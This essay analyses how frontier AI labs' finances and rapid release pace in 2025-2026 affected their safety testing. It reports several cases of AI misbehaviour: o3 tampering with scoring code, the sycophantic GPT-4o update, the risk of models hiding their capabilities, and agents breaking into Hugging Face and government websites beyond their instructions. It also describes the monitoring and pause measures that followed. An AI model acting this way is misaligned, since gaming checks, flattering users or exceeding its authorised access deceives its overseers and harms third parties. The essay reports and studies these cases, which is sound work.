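Anthropic's margins seem to have improved a great deal. Sevilla and colleagues cite a projected gross margin of about 40% for Anthropic in late 2025. By September 2026 it was 80% before training costs, according to *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026). The two figures may not count the same costs. For example, they may treat the cost of serving free users differently. But at an 80% margin, GPT-5 would have earned back its $5 billion cost in a little over four months, almost exactly as long as it lasted. So it may be that OpenAI's frontier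 models didn't pay for themselves in 2025 but Anthropic's did a year later.

OpenAI was still far from covering its costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article that cites the Wall Street Journal, adds that this loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. The adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

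Altman's explanation, that OpenAI loses money only because it is training the next model, could account for a loss of this size. But the published figures don't separate training costs from inference costs, so outsiders can't check it. The two companies' revenues also aren't fully comparable. Dina notes that Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. That makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's.

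OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, then recovered in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery partly to demand for the company's more recent models. A release can therefore be worth its cost if it wins customers, even if the model itself never breaks even.

The bigger risk in late 2026 was paying for models that did not yet exist. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei described the problem in February. Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so a lab has to commit the money before it knows what its revenue will be. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could in theory pass $1 trillion within that time. A lab that bought computing power on that assumption could go bankrupt if its revenue fell short.

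By November Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the one before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow a little less than fivefold a year, about half the pace in Amodei's example. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks Anthropic could easily pay if growth stayed exponential, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code was nearing its limit.

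OpenAI's forecasts had already proved unreliable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Altman has said that people should worry about OpenAI's spending only if it ends up with a large amount of computing power that it can't sell at a profit. Anthropic had too little compute in the third quarter, and spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity.

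## Do frequent releases cut into safety testing?

OpenAI gave safety testers six months with GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. In 2025 the company released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 four weeks after that. A lab with so little time to earn money from a model has a reason to test it for less time, and critics said in 2025 that OpenAI was cutting its testing time. OpenAI's view was that releasing models in small steps made them safer.

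### Racing and iterative deployment

Critics argue that the incentives to release early lead labs to cut safety testing. While a lab tests a model, a rival may be selling a better one. If one lab shortens its tests, the others feel pressure to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

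OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases each improvement, watches how people use it, and fixes the faults before releasing something more capable. This can uncover rare faults that testers would miss. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations with it have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. A service with ten million conversations a day will produce about 100 examples on the first day. If the new model differs only slightly from the last one, engineers have fewer possible causes to check.

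But those 100 examples also mean that 100 people got a harmful answer. Iterative deployment therefore works best when each failure does limited harm, people notice it, and the lab can undo it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose these risks partly because the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a lab can't safely wait for the public to discover that its model helps people make a biological weapon.

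### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarized in Chivers 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Some testers had less than a week. One called this "reckless" and said that OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved. City AM also reported that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

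When a journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had just updated. In it, OpenAI says that reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without much new training, so its tests had to keep up. OpenAI now runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model, to check whether the automated tests measure the right things. If a model's automated scores stay below a preset level, an internal safety group can clear it without a deep dive.

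Automation plausibly explains some of the reduction in testing time. Computers can run thousands of tests in a few days, and a model that closely resembles an earlier one needs fewer new tests. But automated tests only approximate the danger, and a tester with less than a week can't do much of the slower work that would show where those tests are wrong. The Financial Times report is good evidence that OpenAI tested its models for less time as competition grew, but it doesn't identify a dangerous fault that a longer test would have caught.

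Frequent releases don't have to mean short tests. OpenAI launched a model every 41 days on average in 2025, and it could have kept that pace with six months of testing per model by testing four or five models at once. Each model would then have been six months old at launch. The top ECI score rose by about 12 points that year, so OpenAI's newest product would typically have been about 6 points behind the best model it could have released without the wait. The main obstacle to long tests was the risk of falling behind rivals, rather than the number of launches.

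### How long outside evaluators had

METR's access to models did not simply shrink in 2025. It received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February. METR spent 15 days working on o3 and o4-mini, which came out in April, according to the system card, the safety report that OpenAI (2025) published with the models. It again worked on earlier versions rather than the final ones.

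Two weeks was enough for METR to find that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scored its work. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, it cheated successfully in 5 of 24 attempts. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts, and about 3,000 for one that occurs in 0.1%. Extra time helps with this, but METR also warned of a problem that time alone would not solve. A model might deliberately hide what it can do, and evaluators who can't examine its reasoning might never notice.

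METR got more help with its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation as "a big step forward". METR could study the model's reasoning, which suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR also assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its November release, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

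METR's evaluations became more thorough in a year when OpenAI made nine launches. But METR is only one evaluator, and Axios reported in July 2026 that some others were getting far less time than before.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, until mid-April. Google said that it had already tested the model and that the release was experimental, so the card could wait.

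If that is right, the pace of releases delayed the model card but not the testing. The delay still mattered, because outsiders could not check the testing while the public was already using the model. o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ECI in mid-April, at about the time Google published the card, so Gemini had no card for nearly all of its time in the lead. When leads are this short, a card that is three weeks late may describe a model that is no longer the best available. Google could have avoided this by finishing the card before the launch, which would have delayed the launch by a few weeks.

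### A clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements for a type of risk if a rival releases a model that is high-risk in that area without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first have to confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

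The argument for the clause is that one company's strict safeguards achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. One weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards were twice as strong as a rival's, the clause could let OpenAI weaken them until they were only slightly stronger. Another weakness is that if several labs adopted the same clause, each could judge its own adjustment harmless even though the adjustments together caused harm.

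The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safety standards. It only describes what the company might do, so it is not evidence of a lapse.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

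The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on their own. One rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a trial, a small share of real users also seemed to like the new model. The only doubts came from some of the company's expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put the good results ahead of their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

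Nothing in this account suggests OpenAI was rushing to meet a deadline. More time with the same tests would probably not have helped, and a longer trial might just have drawn more praise from users. The main causes were a missing test and too much trust in users' approval. Haste may have played some part in the final decision, since OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week to find out what was bothering its testers.

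OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so the company did not announce it in advance and said little about it in the release notes. It described its safety testing publicly only for big launches. Afterwards it concluded that "there’s no such thing as a “small” launch". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more worried by what the episode implied about the company's control of its models. He told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Under OpenAI's published guidelines, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic.

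Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the rollout and could return to the previous version. But the update, though technically small, went to ChatGPT's users in general after the small trial that should have caught the problem failed to do so. Real-world use also reveals faults much more reliably when people complain about them than when people enjoy them.

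### Updates that stay below the trigger

Frequent small releases are also a problem for safety rules that apply only to a "new model" or a large enough jump in capability. Each update can be too small to trigger the rules, even though the updates together produce a much better model.

OpenAI's releases in 2025 show how this could happen. The company's best ECI score rose by 12.4 points over the year, but no release beat the previous best by more than 4.8 points. A rule requiring full safety testing only for models that gained at least 5 points on the previous best would not have applied to any OpenAI release that year. If the rule had instead compared each model with the last one to undergo full testing, starting with o1, it would have applied twice, to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

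OpenAI's actual policy was stricter than the first of these rules because it covered every frontier model the company planned to release. However, it covered incremental updates and distilled models only if they had "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A footnote adds that a model adapted from one already judged to be below the danger level would normally need no extra safety measures, unless there was reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI could therefore release a series of modest, expected improvements without the full process, depending on which earlier model it used for comparison.

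Anthropic's 2024 safety policy dealt with this more directly. It required comparing each model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, and it required a new assessment once six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. A time limit works even if every update is tiny. But a lot can change in six months. Anthropic's best score rose by 5.5 points between August and November 2025.

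Laws have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models that count as frontier models in California or as posing systemic risk in the European Union. California's definition depends on training compute, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so a lab can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. But compute is an imperfect guide to capability. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 12 points higher.

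### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 the most serious problems arose before models reached the public. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that some staff with access to a model built to work on tasks for a long time had seen kinds of failure that pre-release tests missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

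The staff trial is a better example of iterative deployment than the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI found the faults while few people were using the model. The Hugging Face break-in is harder for either side to use as evidence. It happened during a test, so releasing models less often would not have prevented it, and small public releases could not have revealed the danger in time.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of its two danger levels. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified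 adequate safeguards. In practice, it resumed some work under tighter controls and kept the rest paused.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored, and said that securing its research systems had delayed frontier research. According to Fortune (2026), the new monitoring system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to pause the training run or test.

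A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without permission. On 28 September the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI delayed it because of its behaviour even though the update was small, effectively from 6.0 to 6.1. By contrast, in April 2025 the company released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

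The first pause lasted two weeks and the second lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. Together they were shorter than the average gap of 38 days between OpenAI's launches earlier that year. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's changes to its procedures may matter more. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that a lab should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that frontier training now takes place without internet access and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

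These reviews partly solve the problem of small updates because they depend on what a lab is about to do with a model, not on whether the model has a new name. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company also invited four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to work inside it. Evaluators already working there don't have to start from scratch a week before each launch.

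### Proposals to slow the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was about how fast AI might improve itself, which pre-release tests do little to control. The word "pacing" spread quickly, but in August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

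Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by the end of November Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models much stronger than their predecessors. The aim is to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the development of its successor.

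The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would constrain Anthropic much more than its voluntary 14-day wait. In 2026, up to mid-August, Anthropic launched a model every 32 days on average, so the voluntary wait fits between two launches, while the legal one would span two or three. Anthropic could keep releasing products during the legal wait, but it would have to build them with an older model's help.

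This proposal also depends on which models trigger the wait. If the law applied only to a "much stronger" model, a lab could deploy a slightly better one every few weeks and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, but they would need a measure that labs can't easily game. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI has suggested for shared safety standards, would capture the total improvement in base models but miss most of what reinforcement learning adds.

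Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise safety standards. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and OpenAI announced its own in November, which fits this account. But a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI had just been through a series of incidents, so Anthropic's example may not have been OpenAI's main reason. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real", and that a safety-minded lab speeds up the whole field by staying in front.
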